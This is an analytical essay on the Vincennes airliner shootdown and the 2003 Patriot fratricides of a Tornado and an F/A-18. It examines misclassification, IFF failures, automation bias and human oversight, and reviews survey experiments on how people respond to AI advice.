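Dotterway tried to test Rogers's account with the figures in Fogarty's report. She collected 15 readings from the tapes, including the five-second look at TN 4474, and 18 altitudes that 12 crew members had recalled. She then calculated the correlation between altitude and time for each set. Correlation runs from −1 to +1, and the points lie close to a straight line when it is near either end. It was +0.979 for the tape readings, which indicates a steady climb, and −0.488 for the recollections, which indicates a loose downward trend.

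Dotterway next sorted the recollections by how much they differed from the tapes. She removed seven that were within 2,000 feet and three miles, and two more that seemed out of place. The remaining nine, from eight people, gave a correlation of −0.842, and adding the reading for TN 4474 strengthened it to −0.899. She concluded that the crew had probably been seeing data from the A-6, and that stress was less important than Fogarty had thought.

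The numbers are correct, but they do not support this conclusion. Dotterway removed every recollection that agreed with a climbing aircraft and then found that the rest described a descending one. The rest would have described a descent whatever had caused the errors. A crew that confused range with altitude, or remembered the airliner's fall after the hit, would also have recalled decreasing altitudes.

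The strong correlation also depends heavily on one person's memory of 12,000 feet at 25 miles. The other eight recollections in her table give a correlation of only about −0.46. All the times are rounded to the minute, so the nine points cover only three times. One of the nine is an altitude that an operator only heard about.

Her comparison also contains evidence against the A-6 explanation. The distances people remembered were close to the airliner's true distance, and only the altitudes were far off. An operator who had called up TN 4474 would have seen a range of about 110 miles on the same read-out. Her explanation therefore requires people to have taken the altitude from one aircraft and the distance from the other. That is possible, since the large screens showed the airliner's position, but it is a lot to assume about eight people. In the published timeline, only one operator called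 up TN 4474 after the number had moved to the A-6.

The remembered speeds are better evidence than the correlations. Two people recalled speeds of 445 and 450 knots, both within 3 knots of the 448 on the tapes for TN 4474, and neither of Fogarty's simpler explanations accounts for this. But these are only two recollections, and one person may have got the figure from the other or from the ship's written report. Rogers's figure of 459 knots adds little, because he gave it years later and had a strong interest in the answer.

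Roberts, who had supervised Dotterway's thesis, treated its conclusion more cautiously. In *Reconstructing Combat Decisions* she presented it as one interpretation among several and doubted that anyone would ever know for certain. *The Vicennes incident*, a later article she wrote with Dotterway more than five years after the shootdown, describes the evidence more fairly than the thesis did. It calls the exchange of track numbers "one possible explanation" and asks how far the exchange could have contributed.

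### From an opinion to a research program

The stress explanation had more influence. On 6 October 1988, five psychologists testifying for the American Psychological Association told a panel of the House Armed Services Committee that "predictable failings" of human judgment under intense stress, compounded by complex technology, had clearly contributed to the shootdown. As Roberts points out, they based this on Fogarty's report and his superiors' endorsements. They had not examined the crew, so their testimony was not independent support for Fogarty's view.

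The psychologists also asked for more money to study decisions in combat, and Congress authorized a Navy research program called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress, or TADMUS. Roberts objects that an opinion had come to be treated as established fact. Fogarty had said stress may have distorted the data, the psychologists said it had clearly contributed, and researchers in the new program then used Vincennes as their example of what stress does to decisions. One of the papers she cites, by Gary Klein and Caroline Zsambok, dates from April 1992, two months before Dotterway finished her thesis.

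Roberts's criticism is fair about the cause of this error. It does not undermine the research, since stress can impair decisions whether or not it did so on Vincennes. But establishing what happened there would require a complete record of which tracks each operator hooked in the last two minutes, which research on stress could not provide. The tapes held this information for many of the consoles, but not for those of Rogers and Golf Whiskey.

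### Training or software

Each explanation calls for a different remedy. If stress and expectation caused the false reports, the Navy had to change how it chose and trained its crews. Fogarty recommended a study of stress on modern warships, including whether the Navy should draw up a psychological profile for their crews. Crist suggested building stress into battle simulations. Fogarty also proposed missile exercises in which some target drones would fly like airliners, near others that behaved like attackers.

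Training of this kind would have done little about a reused track number, because even a perfectly calm operator who typed 4474 would have got the wrong aircraft. Software could fix this by alerting operators when a track's number changes, keeping an old number out of use for several minutes, or taking anyone who types the old number to the right track. None of this should have been difficult, because Aegis also gave each track a hidden internal number. The number that operators used had changed without warning, but according to Dotterway, the airliner's internal number stayed the same from first detection to impact.

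Confusion between range and altitude needs its own remedy, such as a clearer read-out and a rule that operators always say which of the two they are giving. Crowe's proposal to show "ascending" or "descending" on the large screens would have shown that a false report was wrong, whether it came from expectation, a misread console or another aircraft's data. Nobody would have needed the track's number to see this.

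## How Patriot classified two aircraft as missiles

The reasons Patriot's computer misidentified the Tornado are fairly well known. The official explanation for the F/A-18 is still secret, and people who have studied the case disagree about what the computer was tracking.

### Sorting tracks by how they fly

MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005) explains that Patriot uses a track's altitude, speed and path to tell aircraft from missiles, identify the type of missile and predict where a missile will land. Patriot can predict the landing point because a ballistic missile, once its engine stops, follows a curve set mainly by gravity and air resistance. The computer extends that curve to the ground and checks whether it ends inside the area the battery defends.

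Anti-radiation missiles are harder to describe in a program because different models fly at different speeds and heights. According to the Ministry of Defence, the programmers based Patriot's criteria on the many models available around the world, so they were "very broad". The criteria covered a track's flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of an IFF response. The ministry did not publish the exact limits.

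A single rule written to cover several missiles can also match an aircraft. Suppose one missile approaches at 500 knots in a shallow descent and another at 1,300 knots in a steep dive. A rule that covers both must accept any speed from 500 to 1,300 knots and any angle from shallow to steep. A jet returning to land at 500 knots in a shallow descent also fits the rule. Adding more missiles can widen these limits but never narrow them, and the program will accept many combinations of speed and angle that no missile on the list flies.

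The British board of inquiry thought the criteria for classifying a track as an anti-radiation missile should have been "much tauter" and based on the known threat from Iraq. A tighter rule could miss a weapon that intelligence officers did not know Iraq had, and the missile would then hit the radar. But there was good reason to accept that risk. Theodore Postol, an MIT professor and longtime critic of Patriot, said in The Register's *Patriot missile* that the only anti-radiation missile in the region was the American HARM. If so, every track that Patriot put in this class was either a friendly missile or a mistake.

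After classifying a track, Patriot fires in semiautomatic mode only if an operator authorizes it, and in automatic mode unless an operator stops it, according to *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017). An engineer at the main contractor told John Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, that the company had adapted the automatic mode's logic from Safeguard. Safeguard was an American system of the 1970s for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works much lower, among friendly aircraft, where Hawley thought a wrong classification was considerably more likely.

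### The Tornado

As the Tornado, the second of a pair, began its descent toward Ali Al Salem air base, its flight profile matched the one Patriot used to identify anti-radiation missiles. It also met the other criteria, because it was heading for the battery and did not respond to IFF interrogation.

The British board found that the Tornado's crew had followed the published speeds and heights for the return, and it criticized the planning. The aircraft might have flown a different route if the people who wrote the procedures had taken account of where the Patriot batteries were and how far their missiles could reach. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems*, written before any official findings, had repeated a report that the Tornado missed the zone set aside for friendly aircraft.

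The Patriot crew queried the track by IFF before firing, but this was a weak check on the computer's classification because the computer had already counted the lack of an IFF response as a sign of a missile. A second query could have caught a reply that the first had missed, but it could not help if the transponder had stopped working, because both queries would go unanswered.

The board concluded that the transponder had a fault the aircrew did not know about. Ground staff had tested its encrypted Mode IV before the engines started, and it had passed. A British missile unit that regularly checked departing aircraft logged no problem. But the board found no firm evidence that the Tornado had answered any query during the mission. It ruled out external damage and concluded that the navigator had not switched the transponder off. The most likely cause was a power supply failure, and investigators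 discovered that some such failures might not trigger a cockpit warning. Crews had procedures for flying home without IFF, but would use them only if they knew it had failed.

The battery's Mode IV equipment was working, but the battery had not loaded the codes for the unencrypted Mode I. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it could reach its battalion headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighboring battery. The board thought this might explain the missing codes, which it counted as a contributory factor. This finding is less secure than the others, because Mode I could have helped only if the Tornado's fault had left that mode working, and a complete loss of power would have disabled both modes.

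The computer classified the Tornado as a missile based on one part of its flight, and the crew fired while the missile symbol was still on the screen. The board thought that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed, so a short delay might have saved the aircraft.

Sources disagree about how long the crew could have waited. The British inquiry into this event put it at about one minute. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, an Army study of how the system was designed and tested, puts the decision time at less than 10 seconds. The figures may measure different things, such as the time until the supposed missile would arrive and the time the crew actually took. The British figure is the better guide to the time available because the inquiry examined this event, while Hawley mentions his figure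 in passing to show how fast ballistic missile engagements are.

One of Postol's two objections to the official account concerns speed. A HARM flies at about 2,000 feet a second and a Tornado at about 800, so he asked how software could confuse them. The broad criteria that the board found may explain the confusion. If any missile on the worldwide list was slower than sound, the limits would have had to include the speed of a jet. Nobody can confirm this without seeing the limits.

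Postol also argued that the battery's data recorder could not have been running, which would leave no reliable record of what the operators saw or whether they had queried the Tornado properly. He inferred this from the British summary, which mentions the Tornado's recorder, the wreckage and witness statements but no recording from the battery. If he is right, the evidence of what the crew did is weaker than in the Vincennes case, where tapes preserved the ship's data. But the case for a faulty transponder does not depend only on the crew's account, because the board found no firm evidence that the Tornado's transponder replied to anyone that night.

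### The F/A-18

Two accounts of the F/A-18 shootdown come from people with good access to the evidence. According to one, Patriot tracked a real aircraft but misclassified it as a missile, while according to the other, it displayed a missile that did not exist.

CNA, a research organization that works for the US Navy, gives the first account (CNA 2018). An E-3 radar plane was tracking the two F/A-18s and reporting them as friendly. Patriot was also tracking them, but as "unknown", and it did not match its tracks to the friendly ones from the E-3. It then misclassified the leading jet as a ballistic missile that would land inside the area Patriot was defending. Neither CNA nor the official summary explains how a jet in level flight could look like a falling missile.

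In Hawley's 2017 account, the system reported a ballistic missile that was not there, and investigators later attributed the false track to electromagnetic interference with the radar. The missiles Patriot fired that night were PAC-3s, which carry their own small radar and destroy their targets by hitting them. According to Hawley, the interceptor searched for a ballistic missile, found none and locked on to the F/A-18, which was "in the wrong place at the wrong time".

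Postol had suggested a similar cause in 2005: radar signals from neighboring batteries. A radar that picks up another radar's pulse may time it from when it sent its own, and so calculate the wrong distance. A timing error of 100 millionths of a second changes the calculated distance by about 9 miles. If the error also grows by 10 millionths of a second every second, the object will seem to move at more than 3,000 miles an hour, a plausible speed for a ballistic missile. These figures are only illustrative, and radars have ways of rejecting stray pulses. But the coalition had as many as 62 Patriot fire units in the war, and John Pike, a defense analyst, told MIT Technology Review that the Army had never planned to operate so many so close together.

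Robert Riggs, a television reporter who traveled with a Patriot unit, said that some of the missiles on the operators' screens did not exist "in time and space" and that others were mislabeled US aircraft. Once, a technician from Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, ran into the command post shouting at the crew not to shoot.

The false-track account is somewhat more convincing because it explains how a missile's path could appear on the screen when only jets were in the sky. It also fits Postol's claim that the interceptors had to change course sharply to reach their targets, though he did not have the classified data. But Hawley himself wrote in 2007 that Patriot had misclassified the F/A-18, which is closer to CNA's account. Larry Lewis, a CNA analyst, had studied the war's combat identification failures and briefed the Defense Science Board on Patriot's performance. The two accounts could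 be compatible if stray pulses bounced off the jet and produced a distorted track of it.

The disagreement affects what engineers should have fixed. If Patriot had an accurate track of the jet, stricter criteria might have kept the system from classifying it as a missile. If interference had created a track that moved like a missile, Patriot would have classified it as one even with perfect criteria, and engineers would have needed to fix an earlier step, how the radar handled its signals.

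Accounts also differ on who ordered the launch. The Washington Post reported that the command center ordered the launch of two missiles. The official summary, quoted in NBC News Clone's *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, is more precise. It says that the center ordered the battery "to launch status", that two missiles were then launched, and that someone had violated the proper procedures for obtaining that status.

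Hawley explains how an order to prepare could have launched missiles. After the loss of the Tornado, commanders had told batteries to keep their launchers on standby. The computers could stay in automatic mode, but they could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready, which was meant to give people a second look at each target. On 2 April the tactical director, the officer in charge at the battalion, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The director only wanted to prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, and the first available launcher fired. Hawley thought the director either did not know about the mode or forgot it under pressure.

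CNA agrees that the system engaged automatically a few seconds after the order. A person removed the last barrier to firing and the computer fired, so it is only loosely true that a person ordered the F/A-18 shot down. The safeguard had failed because the same command now both prepared a launcher and gave permission to use it.

An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not stopping the interceptors in flight. Hawley considered this hindsight, and the timing supports him. Navy officials told the father of the pilot, Lieutenant White, that his son had reported two flashes as the missiles launched, less than 10 seconds before they destroyed his jet. CNA more fairly faults the operator for not examining the track before giving the order and for not following the information already available, including the friendly identification.

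The public record does not settle these questions. The Army's inquiry reports and the full report of the Defense Science Board are classified. The Board's task force was still hearing new assessments of the F/A-18 case in March 2004. Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* mentions that White's father posted an accident report on his website. Neither CNA nor Hawley published the radar data that would show whether the track was real.

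### The F-16 that fired on a Patriot battery

In the third incident, a US F-16 fired on a Patriot battery. The crew had reportedly left the system on automatic while they took cover, and its radar wrongly identified the jet as hostile and targeted it. Equipment in the jet warned the pilot that a radar had locked on. Such a warning is good evidence of a threat but much weaker evidence of whose radar it is, and the pilot assumed it was Iraqi. He fired a HARM, a missile that homes in on radar signals. We Are The Mighty, a military website, quotes him as saying afterwards that the battery was "now down one radar" and could no longer use it to target US pilots.

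### Separating the faults

The three incidents are easier to compare when the faults are set side by side.

| Fault | Tornado | F/A-18 | F-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | Criteria broad enough to fit a descending jet | Jet or false track classified as a ballistic missile | Jet reportedly identified as hostile |
| IFF | Transponder failed; battery lacked Mode I codes | Unclear | Unclear |
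| Track correlation | Battery had no direct data link to its headquarters | Patriot did not link its track to the E-3's friendly one | Unclear |
| Rules and procedures | Rules allowed self-defense against a track classified as a missile | Improper order to launch status; batteries on automatic | System reportedly left on automatic |

In the Tornado case, several of these faults had to occur together. The British board concluded that a Mode IV reply would have prevented both the classification and the engagement. Tighter criteria might have prevented them too. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* argues that automation and its speed were probably enough by themselves to cause the shootdown. That is hard to reconcile with the board's conclusion, because the same automated system would not have engaged the Tornado if the aircraft's transponder had been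 working.

The rules of engagement did not stop the other faults from causing deaths. Caplin (2004), then a British defense minister, told Parliament that the rules were not robust enough to protect a friendly aircraft whose IFF had failed. They allowed a crew to fire in self-defense at an anti-radiation missile, but in practice the computer decided whether a track was one, so a crew could follow the rules and still shoot down a friendly aircraft.

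The problems with Mode IV extended well beyond one broken transponder. The Defense Science Board found that it had "performed very poorly" throughout the war and that the same failures had appeared in many training exercises. The board was puzzled that nobody had been determined enough to fix it. It estimated that, with 41,000 coalition flights and about 60 fire units, batteries could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a tiny failure rate could lead to a shootdown.

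A 2003 Army lessons-learned briefing, which Government Executive obtained, gives one reason for the failures. In earlier exercises, so many radars had queried the same aircraft that the aircraft's transponders overloaded and jammed. Adding batteries could therefore make identification worse, even if each battery's equipment worked properly. The briefing recommended relying more on procedures, such as reserved safe areas for friendly aircraft, because these do not depend on a transponder's reply. But procedures can also fail. The Tornado's crew followed the published procedures and died because the planners had not allowed for the Patriot batteries.

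The reasons correlation failed were already known in 1995, when Philip Coyle, formerly the Pentagon's head of testing, reported that the services used different message formats and different algorithms for matching tracks. If two systems place the same jet a few miles apart, or assign different times to their measurements, a strict algorithm may keep two tracks, and a label on one will never reach the other. A looser algorithm would reduce such misses but would also join more tracks that belong to different objects. Both errors may have played a part in the F/A-18 case. CNA describes a friendly label that never reached Patriot's track, while Postol suspected that the system had matched false targets to real aircraft nearby.

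### Repairs and later tests

The quickest changes were restrictions on firing. After the F/A-18 shootdown, the Air Force required batteries to get its permission before engaging anything, even in self-defense. According to The National Interest's *Fact*, commanders also barred crews from setting their launchers to fully automatic and told pilots to use unencrypted IFF, which was more reliable. Using unencrypted IFF would not have helped with a battery that had not loaded the codes.

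These restrictions probably made friendly aircraft safer, but they weakened the defense against ballistic missiles, which often leave too little time to ask permission. Hawley thought the order effectively took Patriot out of the war. Patriot batteries fired no more missiles in the campaign, and Iraq launched no more ballistic missiles for them to stop, so nobody learned how much harm the restrictions might have done. The Air Force still held this authority in 2017.

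The head of RAF Strike Command recommended that every aircraft exchange an IFF query and reply with a control authority after takeoff. He also recommended that the Tornado's cockpit warning cover every kind of IFF failure. Both measures help a crew learn that its transponder has failed, so it can follow the procedures for returning without one. The Ministry of Defence said in May 2004 that it was carrying out the recommendations.

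The Defense Science Board wanted the Pentagon to repair Mode IV, set up safe return corridors and give operators more control over Patriot's major actions. Its task force also heard about the development of Mode V, a newer encrypted IFF. The Army told MIT Technology Review in 2005 that it was already changing Patriot's hardware, software and procedures, but did not describe the changes.

In 2006 the Army tested Post-Deployment Build 6, software written to correct many of the problems from Iraq, with a Patriot unit. It also tested a new battalion-level coordination center, meant to give the people who decided on engagements a better air picture. Hawley, whose team took part in the evaluation, reported that fratricides were still "all-too-frequent", as were dropped tracks and wrong correlations. But the unit had not been properly trained for the test, so it is unclear from the results how much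 of the trouble came from the software.

The next version, Build 6.5, was tested between November 2009 and July 2010. *Patriot/MEADS*, a report by the Pentagon's test office (DOT&E), found that Patriot had improved against some kinds of threat and become worse against others. For the first time in an operational test, the Army linked two simulated batteries so that the battalion received a combined air picture from both, a step toward testing correlation under realistic conditions. The office also judged that the system had become too complex for the training its operators received.

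The 2010 results do not answer the central question about the Tornado, which is whether Patriot's computer could tell a missile from a descending jet with a failed transponder. The test office was still asking the Army to upgrade its simulators to model IFF, and to fly a test against a target that behaved like an anti-radiation missile. It could not determine Patriot's overall performance against such missiles because the Army had no data on how well the interceptors destroyed them. Even those data would not have answered the question about the Tornado. For that, the Army would have needed to include friendly aircraft with failed transponders in the test and count how many the computer classified as missiles.

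Hawley wrote in 2017 that incidents like those of 2003 still occurred in operational tests of new Patriot software, especially when events departed from the script. He gave no rates, so it is unclear from his account whether such incidents had become less common.

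## When operators trusted the machine and when they did not

Too much trust in machines largely explains the two Patriot shootdowns, in which crews acted on a computer's wrong classifications. On Vincennes, the computer had the right altitude and IFF code, but the senior officers trusted their colleagues' wrong reports without checking them.

### Automation bias, complacency and algorithm aversion

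Automation bias means accepting a machine's output without giving contrary evidence enough weight. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), distinguishes two kinds of error. A person makes an error of commission by following a machine's wrong advice, and an error of omission by doing nothing because the machine raised no alarm.

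Operators whose system has worked for months may become complacent, stop checking it, and miss the evidence that it has gone wrong. Automation bias can lead even an operator who is watching closely, and who sees that something doesn't fit, to decide that the computer must be right.

Algorithm aversion is the opposite mistake: rejecting a machine's output in favor of one's own judgment, despite evidence that the machine is more reliable.

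These failures need different remedies. Regular checks may help a complacent operator, but not one who sees contrary evidence and dismisses it. Warning crews about a machine's mistakes may reduce automation bias but increase algorithm aversion. A bad outcome is poor evidence that any of these failures occurred, because a sensible person will sometimes trust a reliable system when it is wrong. We need to know what evidence the operators had and what they did with it to tell which failure occurred.

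### How Patriot crews learned to trust the computer

In 2004, Major General Michael Vane, then chief of the Army's air defense branch, asked the Army Research Laboratory how to keep operators alert during "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". He worried about what he called operators' "absolute trust in automation". Hawley's team spent that summer and fall reading the inquiry reports, interviewing people who knew the system, and watching crews train.

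The team found that the Army had taught its crews to trust the system. According to Hawley, Patriot's culture emphasized "reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question". The Army's board of inquiry criticized training built on "rote drills" and concluded that Patriot was too lethal for crews with so little preparation. The Army also tended to put inexperienced people in key positions.

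The Army had been more cautious when it first fielded Patriot in 1984. Hawley recalls that its guidance told crews not to use the automatic mode because the software handled unusual or ambiguous situations badly. In the 1991 Gulf War, crews used that mode against Iraqi Scud missiles because they could not work through a ballistic missile engagement fast enough by hand. The apparent success made the Army complacent, and it cut training and used less experienced crews. By 2002, according to Kahn and colleagues, official guidance made automatic engagement the default.

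Hawley had warned against this in a 1992 paper. A senior specialist on the Army's investigation later told him that the paper had "predicted everything that happened to Patriot" in the war. Hawley therefore has some stake in this explanation, but the Army's board and the Defense Science Board also called for better training. The Defense Science Board also wanted operators to have more control.

The crews also trusted Patriot partly because nobody had told them about its known faults, which makes it hard to call them biased. Operational tests before the war had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified tracks. Hawley found that the developers had not fully corrected the problem and that operators' training did not cover it. The Army had assumed that operators would make up for the computer's mistakes, but it never tested whether they could.

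For this reason, Hawley's team did not put most of the blame on the crews. In *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011), Hawley traces the problem to "undisciplined automation", in which designers automate every function they can and leave people to watch for mistakes. He argues that people do this badly because they struggle to stay alert when almost nothing goes wrong, and they lose track of the situation when they do less of the work themselves. When something does go wrong, they notice it late and need time to work out what is happening.

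Over a longer period, operators may also lose the skills they would need to take over. Hawley compares this with airline pilots who rely heavily on automated flight controls. Simulators only partly solve the problem, because it is hard to train people for the extreme situations where they most need to step in. His account is plausible, but he gives no measurements of declining skill among Patriot operators. In 2003 a lack of initial training was probably the bigger problem, since many operators had never had the chance to become experts.

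Automation bias fits the F/A-18 case better than the Tornado case. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had little on their screens to contradict the computer, since the aircraft did not answer identification signals and they would have expected the same of a missile. In the F/A-18 case, a radar plane had identified the jets as friendly, and CNA faulted the operator for not using the available information. But the officer who brought the launchers to ready apparently did not mean to fire, so trust in the computer explains only part of the mistake.

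We also don't know how often crews wrongly trusted Patriot. Two of the eleven US engagements in the war were against friendly aircraft, but we can't measure automation bias without knowing how many false classifications the crews saw and correctly ignored, and nobody has published that number.

### When a human veto is only nominal

The Pentagon required "positive human control" over systems like Patriot, but Hawley says it never clearly defined the term. In his experience, officials were satisfied if there was "a warm body at the system's control station". A person at the console can prevent a mistake only if they have enough time, independent information and skill.

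The Patriot crew that fired on the Tornado had at most about a minute to notice the track, look for other evidence and decide. If an operator runs out of time in semiautomatic mode, Patriot does not fire, because it needs the operator's approval. In automatic mode, it can fire on a friendly aircraft while the operator is still deciding.

More time does little to help an operator who can see only the evidence the computer has already used. Suppose a computer wrongly marks ten friendly jets with broken IFF transponders as missiles. An operator who can only repeat the IFF check will get no reply from any of the jets and will approve all ten mistakes. If the operator can also ask an air controller whether friendly jets are due along that route, they might catch most of the mistakes.

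Operators need skill to know which evidence to look for and when the software is likely to be wrong. Without it, approving the computer's recommendation is the only thing they can do with any confidence. Hawley concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system", whatever mode it is in.

### Trust in colleagues on Vincennes

Fogarty wrote that if Rogers had relied only on the ship's combat system for tactical information, he "might not have engaged". The system showed neither the Mode II code nor the descent, so Rogers would have had two fewer reasons to think he was under attack.

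Fogarty thought better use of the data might have prevented the shootdown, but he did not claim that the computer had recognized an airliner. Even if the crew had used the data better, the computer would still have shown an aircraft labeled "unknown, assumed enemy" flying toward the ship from an airfield that Iranian fighters used. Rogers would also still have known that the aircraft had not answered his warnings.

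Some later accounts, including the CSET brief, claim that Aegis identified the aircraft as civilian. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) also claims that the crew rejected this identification, and uses the case to show the harm that algorithm aversion can do. But Crowe had written in 1988 that Aegis could not identify an aircraft's type. Its data showed a civilian-compatible IFF code and a steady climb, from which a person could have concluded that the track was an airliner. Aegis itself never identified the track as an airliner, so the crew could not have rejected that identification.

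The crew did not knowingly reject the altitude data. Golf Whiskey, Rogers's air defense adviser, had the correct altitude on a read-out in front of him but did not check it. In testimony quoted in Crist's endorsement of Fogarty's report, he said he had "reacted to people" he had worked with and knew to be reliable, and that he "had no reason to doubt them" when they reported a descending aircraft.

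Golf Whiskey's error resembles automation bias, except that he trusted people instead of a machine. He accepted a conclusion from a source that had usually been right, without looking at evidence that would have contradicted it. Training him to be more skeptical of computers would not have helped, and might have made him less likely to check the read-out.

The way Rogers had organized the command center made this kind of trust more likely. For the Gulf, he had moved his best air defense officer, who had served on the ship for five years, to the Golf Whiskey position beside him. An inexperienced officer took over coordinating the ship's own air defense team. Crist thought this had removed a second check on the team's reports, although he considered the change tactically sound and did not think Rogers could have foreseen the result. The officer at Golf Whiskey also had to relay reports by radio,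 which Fogarty believed had left him less able to assess the aircraft himself. Rogers practiced "command by negation", in which subordinates act unless the commander objects, so he depended heavily on what they told him.

It was also easier for a captain to listen to reports than to check them against the Aegis displays. After visiting a mock-up of the displays, Crowe wrote that a captain needed a way to separate crucial information from the rest without looking back and forth between screens.

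Crowe defended the officers' reliance on their team, rightly arguing that nobody in combat can double-check every piece of data. But he also thought a senior officer should confirm important reports, such as a descending altitude, especially when they arrive just before the captain has to decide. That compromise is reasonable because, by Crowe's account, 20 to 30 seconds passed between the first report of a descent and the decision to fire, which was long enough to check the altitude.

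Some evidence from Vincennes also suggests too much trust in machines. The crew treated one brief IFF reading as proof of an F-14, although a person, not the computer, had linked that reading to the airliner. Fogarty listed confidence in Aegis among the reasons Less, the admiral at Bahrain, agreed to the engagement. Less could not see the ship's data, so the reputation of Aegis may have made him more willing to believe a label that people had supplied.

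### Army and Navy practice

Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita use Patriot and Aegis to argue that organizations shape how much people rely on automation. The two systems can do many of the same things, but the Army has used Patriot differently from the way the Navy has used Aegis.

| | Army Patriot | Navy Aegis |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic identification | Computer can label tracks as friendly, unknown or hostile | Crews can switch on rules that do the same |
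| Automatic firing | Available; an operator can stop it | Available; an operator can stop it |
| Guidance | Automatic engagement as the default in 2002 | Preference for decisions by people |
| Identifying a track | Two people in a van carry out engagements | Several qualified sailors share the task, even in automatic modes |
| Training | Routine drills and trust in the system | Warnings that IFF equipment may be faulty |

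The comparison is good evidence that technology alone does not determine how much people rely on it, but weaker evidence about what caused the shootdowns. The Navy manual that Kahn and colleagues quote dates from 1991, three years after Vincennes fired, and their description of the Aegis modes relies partly on a 2003 thesis. The two services also had different tasks. Patriot crews in Iraq were mainly watching for ballistic missiles, which leave less time for discussion than an approaching aircraft usually does.

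We also cannot tell from the comparison which approach is safer without knowing how many friendly or civilian aircraft each service's crews had tracked and how many real attacks they had stopped. Having more people identify a track gives a crew more chances to catch a mistake, but on Vincennes it also meant that more people could repeat the same mistake.

Operators can distrust a machine and still be willing to fire. The Navy manual warned that IFF might not be working properly and told crews to get more aircraft to look at the contact. But if time was short and they could not get the right reply, the manual said, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy". A crew following this advice could shoot down a friendly aircraft whose transponder had failed.

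### Experiments with simulated advice

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Horowitz and Kahn tried to measure these tendencies with a simple aircraft identification task. They gave it to 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, in a 2022 survey.

Participants compared features such as the shape of the wings and tail to decide whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds with partly hidden aircraft and a time limit of 7 or 10 seconds. In most rounds they then received advice from either an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing.

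People who knew least about AI changed their answers after AI advice about 20% of the time. The rate was 25% for people with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as evidence that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI, while more knowledge makes them more discerning.

The main result, though, measures how often people changed their minds, and changing a wrong answer after good advice is sensible. A separate analysis gives the paper's interpretation some support, because among people who had done poorly during practice, those with more AI background used the advice more accurately. But few people were at the top of the AI background scale, and only 25 of the 9,000 answered both questions testing their knowledge of AI correctly.

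Skill at the task also made a difference. People who got every practice round right changed their answers after AI advice 18% of the time, compared with more than 25% for those who got every round wrong. This fits Hawley's view that people need skill to disagree with a machine, although some of the less skilled people in this study were right to take the advice.

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They invited 529 cadets, and 236 completed the task. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the 2022 survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

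| In the easier rounds with AI advice | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to follow wrong advice | 3.9% (20 of 516) | 9.0% (143 of 1,592) |
| Did not switch after correct advice | 44.4% (229 of 516) | 45.1% (718 of 1,592) |

The cadets were less than half as likely as the public to make an error of commission. However, the totals in the table appear to cover all the easier rounds with AI advice, whether that advice was right or wrong. Each of the 702 members of the public did five easier rounds, each with a four-in-nine chance of AI advice. That gives about 1,560 rounds with advice, close to the 1,592 in the table. If so, the rates understate how often people followed the AI when it was wrong. In a statistical model limited to rounds with wrong advice, the estimated rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public.

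The figures for algorithm aversion are harder to interpret. Kahn and colleagues counted people as rejecting correct advice if they did not switch their answer. If the totals include every round, some of these people may already have been right. The researchers acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own answer. The nearly identical rates are therefore weak evidence that cadets and the public were equally averse to algorithms.

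It is also unclear why the cadets did better. They got 77% of the practice rounds right, while the public got 52%, barely better than guessing. The cadets still did better after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, but five rounds measure ability only roughly. The cadets also took part three years later than the public, after many people had become familiar with AI chatbots, and all attended one American academy. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education helped, but say their study cannot prove it.

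The cadets responded sensibly to information about reliability. They changed their answers nearly twice as often when told that the adviser had been extensively tested, while the public made almost no distinction. Patriot crews lacked such information in 2003 because the Army had not taught them about the classification errors found in tests. Telling operators how often and in what situations a system fails could be a simple way to improve their judgment.

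These experiments can show how a person reacts to a single piece of advice. The researchers assigned the advice at random, so they can be fairly confident that differences between types of advice caused the differences in behavior. But the cadets' task took a median of 12 minutes, which is too short to measure the complacency or fading skills that may develop over months of uneventful shifts. It also did not test errors of omission, and no participant had a team shouting reports or believed that a missile was about to hit them.

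The advice was also wrong about half the time. A working defense system is usually right, which probably makes its operators more trusting. According to a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, people make more automation bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varies. We should therefore not use the 3.9% or 8.3% figure to predict how often a trained Patriot crew would accept a false track. A better test would put real crews through long simulated shifts with rare, unannounced errors.

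### More control and less time

The Defense Science Board recommended moving Patriot toward a "man-in-the-loop" approach, in which operators understand and control each step of an engagement. According to Hawley, it also wanted crews to train on confusing scenarios with "unbriefed surprises".

The Army later added a control called Weapon Safe. As Hawley explains in Armed Forces Journal, operators using it must explicitly approve an engagement before Patriot can fire. This is better than keeping launchers on standby, as crews had done before the F/A-18 shootdown, because readying a launcher no longer also authorizes it to fire. But Weapon Safe would probably not have saved the Tornado, because that Patriot crew believed the computer's classification and chose to fire.

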